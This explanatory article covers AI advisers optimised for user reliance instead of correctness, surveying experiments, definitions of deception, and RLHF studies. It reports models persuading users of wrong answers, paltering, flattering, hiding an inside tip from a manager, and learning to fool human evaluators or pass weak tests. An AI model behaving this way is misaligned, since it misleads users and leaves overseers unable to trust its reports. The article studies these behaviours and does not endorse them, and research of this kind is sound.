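# Deceptive AI advisers: systems built to be relied on rather than to be right

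## What is an adviser that seeks reliance, and how does that differ from helping?

An adviser is a person or system that recommends an answer or action to a user, who makes the decision and bears the result. Conversational AI systems now often advise people, on subjects from homework to medical symptoms. People usually judge an adviser by how well its users fare, but a developer can also build one whose success is measured by whether users follow its advice. Such a reliance-seeking adviser may give good or bad advice, because its objective does not distinguish between them.

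Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, built an adviser of this kind for a set of experiments. Participants answered two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, discussed a few of them with an adviser by text chat, and then answered those again. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It goes down, because the rock pushes aside its own weight in water when it is in the canoe but only its own volume, which is less, when it is on the bottom. Only 19% of the students who tried the question beforehand got it right.

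Suppose a user is asked whether the water level in a pool goes up or down when a rock is moved from a canoe into the water. The user tentatively thinks "down", which is correct, and asks the adviser. The adviser is a language model instructed, "Your only goal is for them to select your answers". Its instructions also say that the answer need not be correct, permit outright lies, and forbid it to change sides. If the researchers have assigned it the answer "up", it might argue that the rock takes up room in the pool and so must raise the water. This sounds sensible but ignores the room that the loaded canoe was already taking up, and it could persuade the user to switch to the wrong answer.

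Another user leans towards "up" and meets the same model, under the same instructions, but with "down" as its assigned answer. This time the model argues for the correct answer, so a user who gives in is better off. Jones and colleagues designed their study this way. Their "helpful" and "unhelpful" advisers both had the goal of persuading the participant, and differed in whether the answers they had to defend were correct.

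### Trust and reliance

Research on automated systems distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Users trust an adviser when they believe it is competent and well meaning, and rely on it when they act on its advice. In their much-cited review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully.

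Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. People may have to rely on a system they trust little, and may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that time pressure and workload also affect reliance. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants gave an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row a reliability score of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had settled on its answer in the last conversation. They had felt very unsure about the question in that conversation, so even poor help may have seemed better than none.

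A reliance-seeking adviser is scored on what users do. Gaining their trust can help it score well, and the instructions in the canoe case tell the model to build rapport. But a user who accepts a recommendation because they are tired counts as much as one who accepts it because they are convinced.

### Where the payoffs part

The conflict between the two kinds of adviser is easiest to state as a matter of payoffs. Take a question with two options. The user earns a point when the final choice is correct, and a helpful adviser earns its point on the same event. A reliance-seeking adviser earns a point when the final choice matches its advice. (For an AI system, "points" stand for whatever its training or instructions treat as success.)

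A reliance-seeking adviser scores when the user follows its advice, so its interests match the user's only when the advice is correct. If the advice is wrong, the adviser still gains if the user follows it, at the user's expense. The difference from helping is clearest when a user overrules a mistaken recommendation. A helpful adviser gains from that, so its objective favours admitting doubt and laying out its reasoning for the user to check. A reliance-seeking adviser scores worse when it is corrected, so it risks losing points by making its errors easier to spot.

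Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied this conflict in an experiment with real money. Quiz takers earned rewards for correct answers to ten two-option questions. The researchers assigned human persuaders an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and rewarded them when the quiz taker chose it. For other quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that had a written instruction instead of a financial incentive.

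Quiz takers answered 70.2% of the questions correctly on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer, and 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. Claude's task was the same in both cases, to persuade the quiz taker to choose the answer the researchers had assigned. Doing so raised the quiz taker's earnings if that answer was correct and lowered them if it was wrong.

### Acceptance, return visits and steering

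"Winning reliance" can name at least three goals, and they call for different behaviour.

The narrowest goal for an adviser that seeks reliance is for the user to accept its current advice. Such an adviser is scored once, when the user decides, so what the user later discovers does not affect its score.

A broader goal is for the user to keep coming back and hand over more and more decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between over-reliance and overdependence in users. They define over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular instance, such as when a programmer accepts insecure code, and overdependence as a lasting habit of substituting the system's judgement for one's own. They note that either can arise without the other. The adviser's goals of having a recommendation accepted and keeping the user coming back can also conflict, since a user who accepts a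 bad recommendation today may not return if they find out it was bad.

Agreement is also not always the best way to get people to ask for advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser argued from the participant's priorities but recommended the option that those priorities seemed to count against. Participants picked it as the one they would ask in 40% of cases, about 10 percentage points more often than an adviser that shared only their favoured decision and about 8 points more often than one that shared both their decision and their reasons.

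People were also less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. When Park and colleagues moved on to new tasks, participants chose no adviser 12% of the time if the task was a consultation, and 38% of the time if the adviser would act on their behalf. These findings all concern hypothetical tasks and dilemmas with no correct answer, so they are evidence of whom people would like to consult, not of whether doing so would be wise.

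Steering differs from both helping and seeking reliance. In steering, a third party gains when the user makes a particular choice, as when a shop's assistant moves customers towards certain products. The adviser's score depends on which option the user chooses, not on whether the choice matches its advice, so it scores even if the customer ignores all its recommendations and buys the product anyway. An adviser that scores on acceptance would get nothing in that case, but unlike the steering adviser, it is free to recommend whatever the user is most likely to accept.

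The model in the canoe experiment lacks this freedom because the researchers fix its answer beforehand and forbid it to change sides. Acceptance and steering are therefore the same in that experiment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that advisers might persuade better if they could choose their own positions.

### One question, three advisers

An example shows how much acceptance of advice can differ from its helpfulness. A user faces many two-option questions and, alone, would answer 60% of them correctly. The user forms a tentative answer before hearing the advice. The user always keeps the answer if the adviser agrees, and switches 60% of the time if the adviser disagrees, whether the advice is right or wrong. The acceptance rate is the share of all questions on which the user's final answer matches the adviser's.

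| Adviser | Acceptance rate | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 60% |
| Knows every answer and reports it honestly | 84% | 84% |
| Always agrees with the user | 100% | 60% |
| Always argues for the wrong answer | 76% | 24% |

Out of 100 questions, the honest adviser, which is always correct, agrees with the user on the 60 that the user has right. It disagrees on the other 40, and the user switches to its answer on 24 of those. The user therefore ends with the adviser's answer, which is also the correct one, on 84 questions. The agreeing adviser always endorses the user's answer, so the user ends with its answer on all 100 questions but is still right on only 60.

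The adviser that always argues for the wrong answer agrees with the user on the 40 questions the user already has wrong. It disputes the other 60 and changes the user's mind on 36 of them. The user ends up with the adviser's answer on 76 questions and keeps a correct answer on only 24.

The adviser that adds nothing has the highest acceptance rate of the three, and the wrong adviser is only eight points behind the honest one. That gap depends on how much the user already knows. If the user were right half the time, the honest and the wrong adviser would both reach 80% acceptance, with accuracies of 80% and 20% respectively. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were close to that starting point, with 49% of their initial answers correct.

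Counting only disagreements does not distinguish the honest adviser from the wrong one either. The switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user ends on the adviser's answer, is 60% for both. It is undefined for the agreeing adviser because there are no disagreements to count.

The example also shows how seeking reliance differs from seeking harm. An adviser that wanted the user to fail would score whenever the final answer was wrong, including when the user rejected a correct recommendation. A reliance-seeking adviser gains nothing from that rejection. If it can choose its advice and knows what the user thinks, it has no reason to argue for wrong answers, since agreeing with the user does better by 24 points in the table. An adviser that scores on a single acceptance is more likely to do damage by leaving the user's mistakes uncorrected. Telling users what they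 already think because it pleases them is one form of sycophancy, and an adviser can end up doing this when its only aim is to have its advice accepted.

The example assumes that people yield equally to true and false arguments, which is too pessimistic for at least some questions. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people ended on Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the truth and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Some of that gap comes from what the quiz takers already knew. But if people who start out 70% accurate yielded equally to both kinds of argument, the second figure would have been well above 50%. Users who can tell good arguments from bad ones accept a wrong adviser's answers less often, but this ability doesn't change how often they accept answers from an adviser that agrees with them.

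### Appropriate reliance

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Accepting bad advice is over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. Older research on automation called these failures misuse and disuse.

Definitions vary in what they compare the advice with. Raees and Papangelis ask whether the advice was correct. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares it with the answer the user would have reached alone. The two definitions give the same result when the user and adviser disagree on a two-option question, because exactly one of them is right. The choice of definition can matter a good deal for a numerical estimate or a treatment plan, because flawed advice may still be better than the user's own answer.

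The agreeing adviser is harder to classify. On 40 of the 100 questions, it endorses the user's wrong answer, and the user keeps it. These are cases of over-reliance under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. A newer scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, excludes them because the user held the wrong answer before receiving the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that nobody can infer reliance when the advice matches the user's first answer.

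Each scheme captures a different effect. The adviser changed none of those 40 answers, so it did no damage compared with having no adviser. But an honest adviser would have corrected 24 of them, and missing those corrections harms a user who thought a second opinion had confirmed the first. A measure that counts only changed answers leaves out this harm.

Researchers also disagree about how much to ask of the user. Raees and Papangelis argue that someone who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system is merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad case by case. That standard is demanding, since a user who is right 60% of the time will do very well by blindly following an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and may be unable to identify the 10% of its advice that is wrong.

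A user who understands how an adviser behaves can sometimes answer correctly without knowing anything about the question. If an adviser always picks the wrong one of two options, a user who knows this can pick the other and always be right. The agreeing adviser can't be used this way, even by a user who knows what it is doing, because its answers add no information to the user's own. Users might learn how an adviser behaves from repeated advice and feedback about the correct answers, but how they should use that knowledge is a separate issue.

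### Why the conflict is easy to miss

Giving good advice is usually an effective way to get people to follow it, because users check some answers and remember some failures. So an adviser that seeks reliance will often do what a helpful one would, and its users will often benefit.

Some simple algebra gives the extent of the overlap. Let the user alone be right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *q*, with their mistakes independent of each other. Let the user give way to a share *s* of disagreements, regardless of who is right. Giving way helps when the user is wrong and the adviser right, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. It hurts in the reverse case, with probability *p*(1 − *q*). The difference between these is *q* − *p*, so the user's final accuracy is

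*p* + *s*(*q* − *p*).

When *p* and *s* are both 0.6, the formula gives the table's 84% for *q* = 1 and 24% for *q* = 0. It doesn't cover the agreeing adviser, because that adviser copies the user's mistakes. Under the formula, a more persuasive adviser (a higher *s*) helps the user if it is more accurate than the user and hurts if it is less accurate.

Suppose better phrasing raises *s* from 0.6 to 0.8. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, acceptance rises from 83% to 92% and the user's accuracy from 78% to 84%. With an adviser that is right 40% of the time, acceptance rises from 79% to 90%, but the user's accuracy falls from 48% to 44%. A developer who looked only at acceptance would count both changes as improvements.

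*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper cautions against interpreting this as better judgement. Its tests found no difference between the effect of explanations on following correct advice and their effect on following incorrect advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. When most of the advice is right, making people more likely to follow any advice raises appropriate reliance without making them better at spotting wrong advice.

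Researchers have not always measured whether people rely on advice separately from whether it helps them. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on AI explanations, reports that earlier studies focused on maximising how much people follow advice. Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments because each measured in some way whether reliance was appropriate, and they excluded several others that had recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching towards its advice.

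## Is such an adviser deceiving its user?

The model in the canoe experiment argues to one user that the water rises and to another that it falls, and its instructions permit it to lie to both. Whether it deceives either user depends partly on what deception requires, which philosophers disagree about.

### Lying, deceiving and not knowing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is traditionally defined as making a statement one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the person end up with the false belief. But it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. For example, an unmarried person can deceive others by wearing a wedding ring.

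If the adviser has worked out that the water falls but argues that it rises, it is lying by the traditional definition. If the user believes the argument, the adviser has also deceived them. This is so even though the adviser is only trying to influence the user's choice, because it does that by trying to make the user believe the water rises. But if a tired user selects "up" without believing it, the adviser hasn't deceived them about the water.

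The model may also never have worked out the answer, since its instructions give it one to defend and no reason to check it. The traditional definitions don't cover this case, because the model doesn't believe that "up" is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson proposed a broader definition, under which it is enough that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim is true. Under this definition, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is has deceived her if the bridge is dangerous.

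Carson's account of lying also requires the speaker to "warrant" the statement, which means promising, at least implicitly, that it is true. People giving advice usually make this promise, unlike negotiators who quote prices while each expects the other to bluff. The consent form in the study by Jones and colleagues warned participants that the research involved some deception, but such a general warning gives them little reason to expect a particular adviser to bluff.

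Carson's definition of deception fits the canoe adviser better than the traditional definition does. However, it awkwardly implies that the adviser deceives a user it talks into "up" but not one it talks into "down", even though it treats both the same way and may have no more information about the water in one conversation than in the other.

### Deception without intention

Some animals mislead others without, as far as anyone knows, intending to. The drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls that make meerkats run from their food, which it then steals. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception that can cover such cases. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on his account, explains that a signal is deceptive if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate and benefits the sender. Accuracy here means the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns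 to the true state.

If the canoe user starts out 60% confident in "down" and the adviser's argument cuts this to 30%, the logarithm of that confidence falls from −0.51 to −1.20, so the first condition holds. If the user then selects "up", the adviser scores, so the second condition holds too. We can check both conditions without settling what the model believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) adopts a definition of this kind, based on whether a system's outputs lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, regardless of its intentions.

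The benefit condition is meant to separate signals that mislead systematically from those that happen to mislead once. It does this badly for a reliance-seeking adviser, which benefits whenever the user accepts its answer. Suppose such an adviser gets the physics wrong and argues for "up" because it believes that answer. This is not deception on the traditional definition or on Carson's, but it meets both conditions of Skyrms's functional definition once the user gives in. A helpful adviser that made the same mistake would not meet them, because it loses when its user is wrong.

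### A definition for AI agents

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023) keeps intention and belief in its definition of deception but defines both in terms of behaviour. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises it, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the claim, which is false, and the deceiver does not believe it.

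An agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is its reason for acting. To test this, suppose the outcome would happen whatever the agent did. If another action would then suit the agent just as well, it was acting for the sake of the outcome. The canoe adviser intends the user's choice in this sense, because if the user were sure to select "up" anyway, the adviser would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

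An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. The canoe adviser would argue for "up" in either case, so it does not believe "up" in this sense, and it deceives any user who comes to believe "up". The definition of deception requires only that the adviser intend the user's decision, whether or not it intends the false belief, so it fits an adviser whose only goal is that decision.

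But when an agent behaves the same way whether a claim is true or false, its behaviour gives no evidence of what it believes, and Ward and colleagues call its belief unidentifiable. Starace and colleagues, who adapt the definition to algorithms, add that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if its claim were true. The canoe adviser wouldn't, so a literal reading of their version doesn't count it as deceptive. They are unlikely to have intended this, since elsewhere they classify influence as deception rather than persuasion whenever the system doesn't operate as though its claim is true.

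### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without caring whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to contradict it, a bullshitter can ignore it. The canoe adviser is closer to a bullshitter than a liar, both in the conversation where it defends "up" and in the one where it defends "down".

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to measure such indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model believes with what it claims, over a set of statements. For the belief, they put each statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to the answer "true". The claim is simply whether the model asserts the statement or denies it. The index is

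1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *σ*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *m*₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, *m*₀ its average belief in those it denies, *σ* the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* the share of statements it asserts. The correlation *r* is near +1 for a sincere model and near −1 for one that systematically says the opposite of what it believes, and the index is close to 0 for both. If the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, *r* is near 0 and the index is near 1. A model that sincerely states false beliefs gets a low score, so the index separates honest error from indifference.

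Liang and colleagues applied the index to shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). They also varied whether the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. This table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

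| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers attribute the change to what the model was willing to report, not to confusion about the facts. The trained model was not wholly indifferent to the truth, since it still claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent, compared with 76 points before training. Asserting a feature without any information about it is clearly bullshit, while asserting one that the assistant knows is missing looks more like lying.

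The index would rate the canoe adviser differently depending on which answers it was assigned, even though its instructions and its concern for the truth stay the same. Suppose the model knows the answers to all the questions. If the researchers assign it sides at random, its claims are unrelated to its beliefs and it scores about 1. In the experiment's "helpful" condition, where every assigned answer is correct, it would score 0 and appear sincere. In the "unhelpful" condition it would also score 0, but with a correlation of −1, so it would appear to be a systematic liar.

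An adviser that always agrees with the user causes a similar problem. If each option is correct half the time and the user is right on 60% of questions, an agreeing adviser that knows the answers scores 0.8. If the user is right on 90%, the same adviser scores 0.2, because the answers it repeats match the truth more often. Indifference depends on whether the advice would have changed if the truth had been different, and a correlation cannot show that.

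### The question and the adviser's aim

The false beliefs discussed so far are about the question, such as where the water goes. A user can also have a false belief about the adviser, such as that it is trying to get the answer right. Frankfurt's account covers this too, because he held that bullshitters claim to be conveying information when they are mainly trying to influence their audience. Liang and colleagues report that Hicks and co-authors (2024) call bullshit "hard" when the speaker misleads the audience about their motives, and "soft" when the speaker is indifferent to the truth but has no hidden agenda.

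An adviser may give true answers to gain trust that it can use later. In one exchange that Jones and colleagues reproduce, an adviser defended the correct answer to each of four questions, then talked the participant out of a correct answer on the fifth. On any of these accounts, the adviser did not deceive the participant about the first four questions. But those conversations could well have left the participant with a false belief about the adviser, and the researchers designed them to affect how participants saw it. Any plan to win trust first and use it later was the researchers', since the model only defended the answers it received.

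An adviser can also hide its aim while making only true claims. Whether this is deception depends on what the user already believes and what the adviser does about it. If the adviser says "let's work out the right answer together" and the user takes this as a sign of good faith, it has caused a false belief, which is deception even on the strict definition. If the user already assumed its good faith and the adviser says nothing, some philosophers count that as deception by omission and others don't. If the user has no view about its aims, silence only leaves them ignorant, which many would not call deception.

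An adviser can mislead a user about the question itself by selecting which true statements to make. An adviser arguing for "up" can truthfully say that the rock takes up room in the pool and leave out the effect of the canoe. This is paltering, the use of a true statement to create a false impression. It is not lying on the traditional definition, because the adviser believes what it says, but it is deception if the user is misled. It also meets Skyrms's conditions if the user becomes less confident in the true answer and the adviser gains.

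Leaving things out does not always mislead. If an adviser gives a weak argument for the correct answer and withholds a decisive one, the user ends up better informed than before, but less so than they could have been. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* objects that some of the signals Skyrms described as deceptive are of this harmless-looking kind.

Paltering seems to harm users. Liang and colleagues estimated how much various kinds of misleading talk reduced the value of people's purchases. After the training, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). These estimates depend on an AI judge to label the replies. Human raters agreed with one another on the labels only slightly better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect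 agreement), though the judge matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time.

Manipulation has no settled definition, but it usually means influencing people through weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them reasons. It need not leave them with a false belief. For example, an adviser that flatters a user into accepting a correct answer has manipulated them without deceiving them about the question. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

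Users can check an adviser's answer more easily than its aim. Looking up the answer exposes a false claim about the canoe, but an adviser with a hidden aim can pass every such check for as long as telling the truth serves that aim. A user who does catch an error still has to work out whether the adviser was mistaken or working against them.

### Whether a language model can intend anything

Several of these accounts depend on what the adviser believes or intends, and a language model may not believe or intend anything. Zhan, Xu and colleagues argue in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that intentional deception requires a theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else believes, and that language models lack one. They call misleading output from these models "banal" deception and attribute it to how companies design their products and to users' biases, such as the tendency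 to treat a chatbot as a person.

One reply is that "belief" and "intention" can stand for patterns in behaviour, which researchers can look for by changing the circumstances. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with a body it cannot change. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, that suggests habit, whereas a poker player facing a sceptical opponent would try something else.

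For an adviser, the corresponding test separates the truth of an answer from its chance of acceptance. The adviser has to be free to choose its answer, so the canoe experiment can't be used unchanged. Instead, a user who leans towards "up" could ask once about moving the rock from the canoe into the pool and once about moving it from the pool into the canoe, which does raise the water. A helpful adviser should change its answer. One that seeks acceptance should say "up" both times if agreement is the surest way to get it. The second half of the test keeps the question the same and changes what the user thinks. If the advice changes with the user's view and not with the water level, the adviser's answers depend on what the user will accept, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. The shopping experiment comes close to the first half of this test, since it changed the facts while the customer's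 wish stayed the same.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a model's answers depend on what the recipient knows. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and now had to tell a manager whether it had received one. When the manager didn't already know, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. One would expect this if misleading the manager was part of the reason for the answer. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, and only 8 points and 1 point for negatively worded ones.

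Simpler kinds of evidence are less reliable. Models pick their words partly at random, so a single false answer may be one to which the model gave a lower probability than the true one. Asking the adviser afterwards what it had in mind doesn't help much either. When Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and later asked which it was, their answers were spread across the ten because they had not chosen one before being asked.

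Even a clear result in the separation test would not show whose aim the adviser is pursuing. Shkolnikov compares the problem to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy is the scriptwriter's. In a further experiment, he gave the models a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful. In another condition he also told them how to conceal, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The canoe adviser's instructions include tactics as well as a goal, so its lies are poor evidence of what the model would do with the goal alone. Smith and colleagues add that a model told to act as a deceiver may only be playing a part.

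None of this changes the outcome for a user who ends up with the wrong answer. It doesn't excuse the developer either, according to Starace and colleagues, who hold developers responsible for a deceptive system even if they didn't understand that it was deceptive. The source of the aim matters more to someone trying to correct the adviser. If the aim comes only from the instructions, changing the instructions should remove it, but if it comes from training, it may persist under instructions that don't mention persuasion.

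## How does an AI system come to seek reliance?

Jones and colleagues gave the canoe adviser its aim in written instructions, but an AI system can also acquire such an aim without them. If the people who rate its answers during training give high marks to whatever convinces them, the training pushes it towards convincing answers. And if a company tries several versions on its users and keeps the one they like or use most, the company may end up with a version that seeks reliance even though nobody trained it to.

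In experiments, researchers have shown the effects of instructions and training. There is much less evidence about products in use, and the most detailed evidence comes from one company's account of an update it withdrew. The claim that companies make their advisers this way for profit is mostly inferred from their incentives.

### Instructions and stated payoffs

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally doesn't see. In it, the company can tell the model to recommend a particular product or to keep the conversation going. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a few sentences can make a general assistant promote a product.

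The company can also tell the model what it stands to gain without specifying a method, for example by telling a sales assistant that it earns more when customers spend more. The model might then choose its messages strategically, according to how the listener will respond. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published economists' standard model of an adviser in this position in 1982.

The adviser knows a number *w* that the user doesn't, and *w* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sends a message, and the user then chooses an action *a*. The user wants *a* to equal *w*, while the adviser wants it to equal *w* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. Their payoffs are −(*a* − *w*)² and −(*a* − *w* − *b*)². Both know *b*. Sending a message doesn't directly change either payoff, and the user can't check whether the message is true. For example, *w* might be the amount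 of insurance a customer needs, and the adviser might want the customer to buy a little more because it earns a commission. This adviser is steering the user, as defined earlier.

Such an adviser can't credibly report *w* exactly. If the user took its reports at face value, it would report *w* + *b*. A user who expected this would subtract *b*, and the adviser would then do better to report *w* + 2*b*, and so on. But the adviser can credibly say which of several intervals *w* lies in, and the user then picks the middle of that interval. This arrangement is stable if an adviser whose *w* falls exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Its ideal action, the boundary plus *b*, must then lie halfway between the middles of the two intervals, which requires each interval to be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

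With *N* intervals, these increases alone take up 2*bN*(*N* − 1) of the available length, so this quantity must be less than 1. The largest number of intervals that fits is

*N*(*b*) = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 √(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For *b* = 0.04 this gives 4, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. A user who hears that *w* is in the top interval knows only that it is above 0.51, and chooses 0.755. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly communicate anything.

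Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the adviser's position. They gave each model the values of *w* and *b* and the payoff rule, and asked it for a message. They made 39,569 model calls and used no human recipients. Instead, they used a statistical procedure to estimate what each logged message implied about *w*.

By default, the models mostly reported the truth plus their bias. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of *w* + *b*. A recipient who knows the bias can subtract it and recover *w*, so these messages reveal far more than the theory allows. On a scale from 0 (no information about *w*) to 1 (full information), they averaged 0.91 at *b* = 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the four intervals. This average excludes Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4% of its replies broke the required format. Telling the models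 to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals there should be, four "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%. The researchers caution that the reasoning models may have remembered the solution from their training data.

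Using the intervals would not have helped the adviser in this experiment. The statistical recipient learned to subtract the bias and ended up at *w*, which gave the adviser a loss of *b*², or 0.0016 when *b* = 0.04. With the four intervals, the adviser's average loss would have been about 0.0148, because the recipient's guesses would have been less precise. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

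A person might not correct for the bias the way the statistical recipient did. A user who doesn't know about the bias and takes the number at face value will choose *w* + *b*, which is the adviser's target. The models' messages were informative, but they were false as statements about *w* whenever there was any bias.

The recipient in *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) was also simulated, but it did take reports at face value. Four small open models had to tell a "client" the position of a red circle on an axis from 0 to 20, and the client would move to exactly the number reported. According to the prompt, the model's simulated pay would be highest if the client ended up three units to one side of the circle. When the prompt gave the position in words, three of the models shifted their reports by exactly three units in all 120 scenes, and the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did so in 19. The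 same three still distorted every report when told that the client wanted the true position.

The models followed the payoff less reliably when they had to read the position from a picture. Qwen2.5-VL 3B followed it in 87 of the 120 scenes, although it read all 120 positions correctly when simply asked for them. The wording of the incentive also had a large effect. Even with the position given in words, this model distorted its report in as few as 7 scenes or as many as all 120, depending on which of five paraphrases of the payoff sentence it saw. Gemma had mostly failed to act on the payment, but it moved its report in every scene when the prompt gave it the same target as an unpaid goal.

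A conflicting payoff is therefore enough to distort what some models report. But models added their bias whether or not the recipient could undo it, which looks more like a simple rule for carrying out a stated preference than a strategy adapted to the recipient. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. A better test would give the same model a credulous recipient in some conversations and a suspicious one in others.

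### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

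Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of all answers. If the model improves until 75% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 70%. But approval also reaches 70% if accuracy stays at 50% and the wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, so the model may learn whichever is easier.

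Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In a programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest available tests.

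People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The false-positive rates below are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

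| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. Afterward, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

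Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this result, which had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could gain reward only by sounding right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

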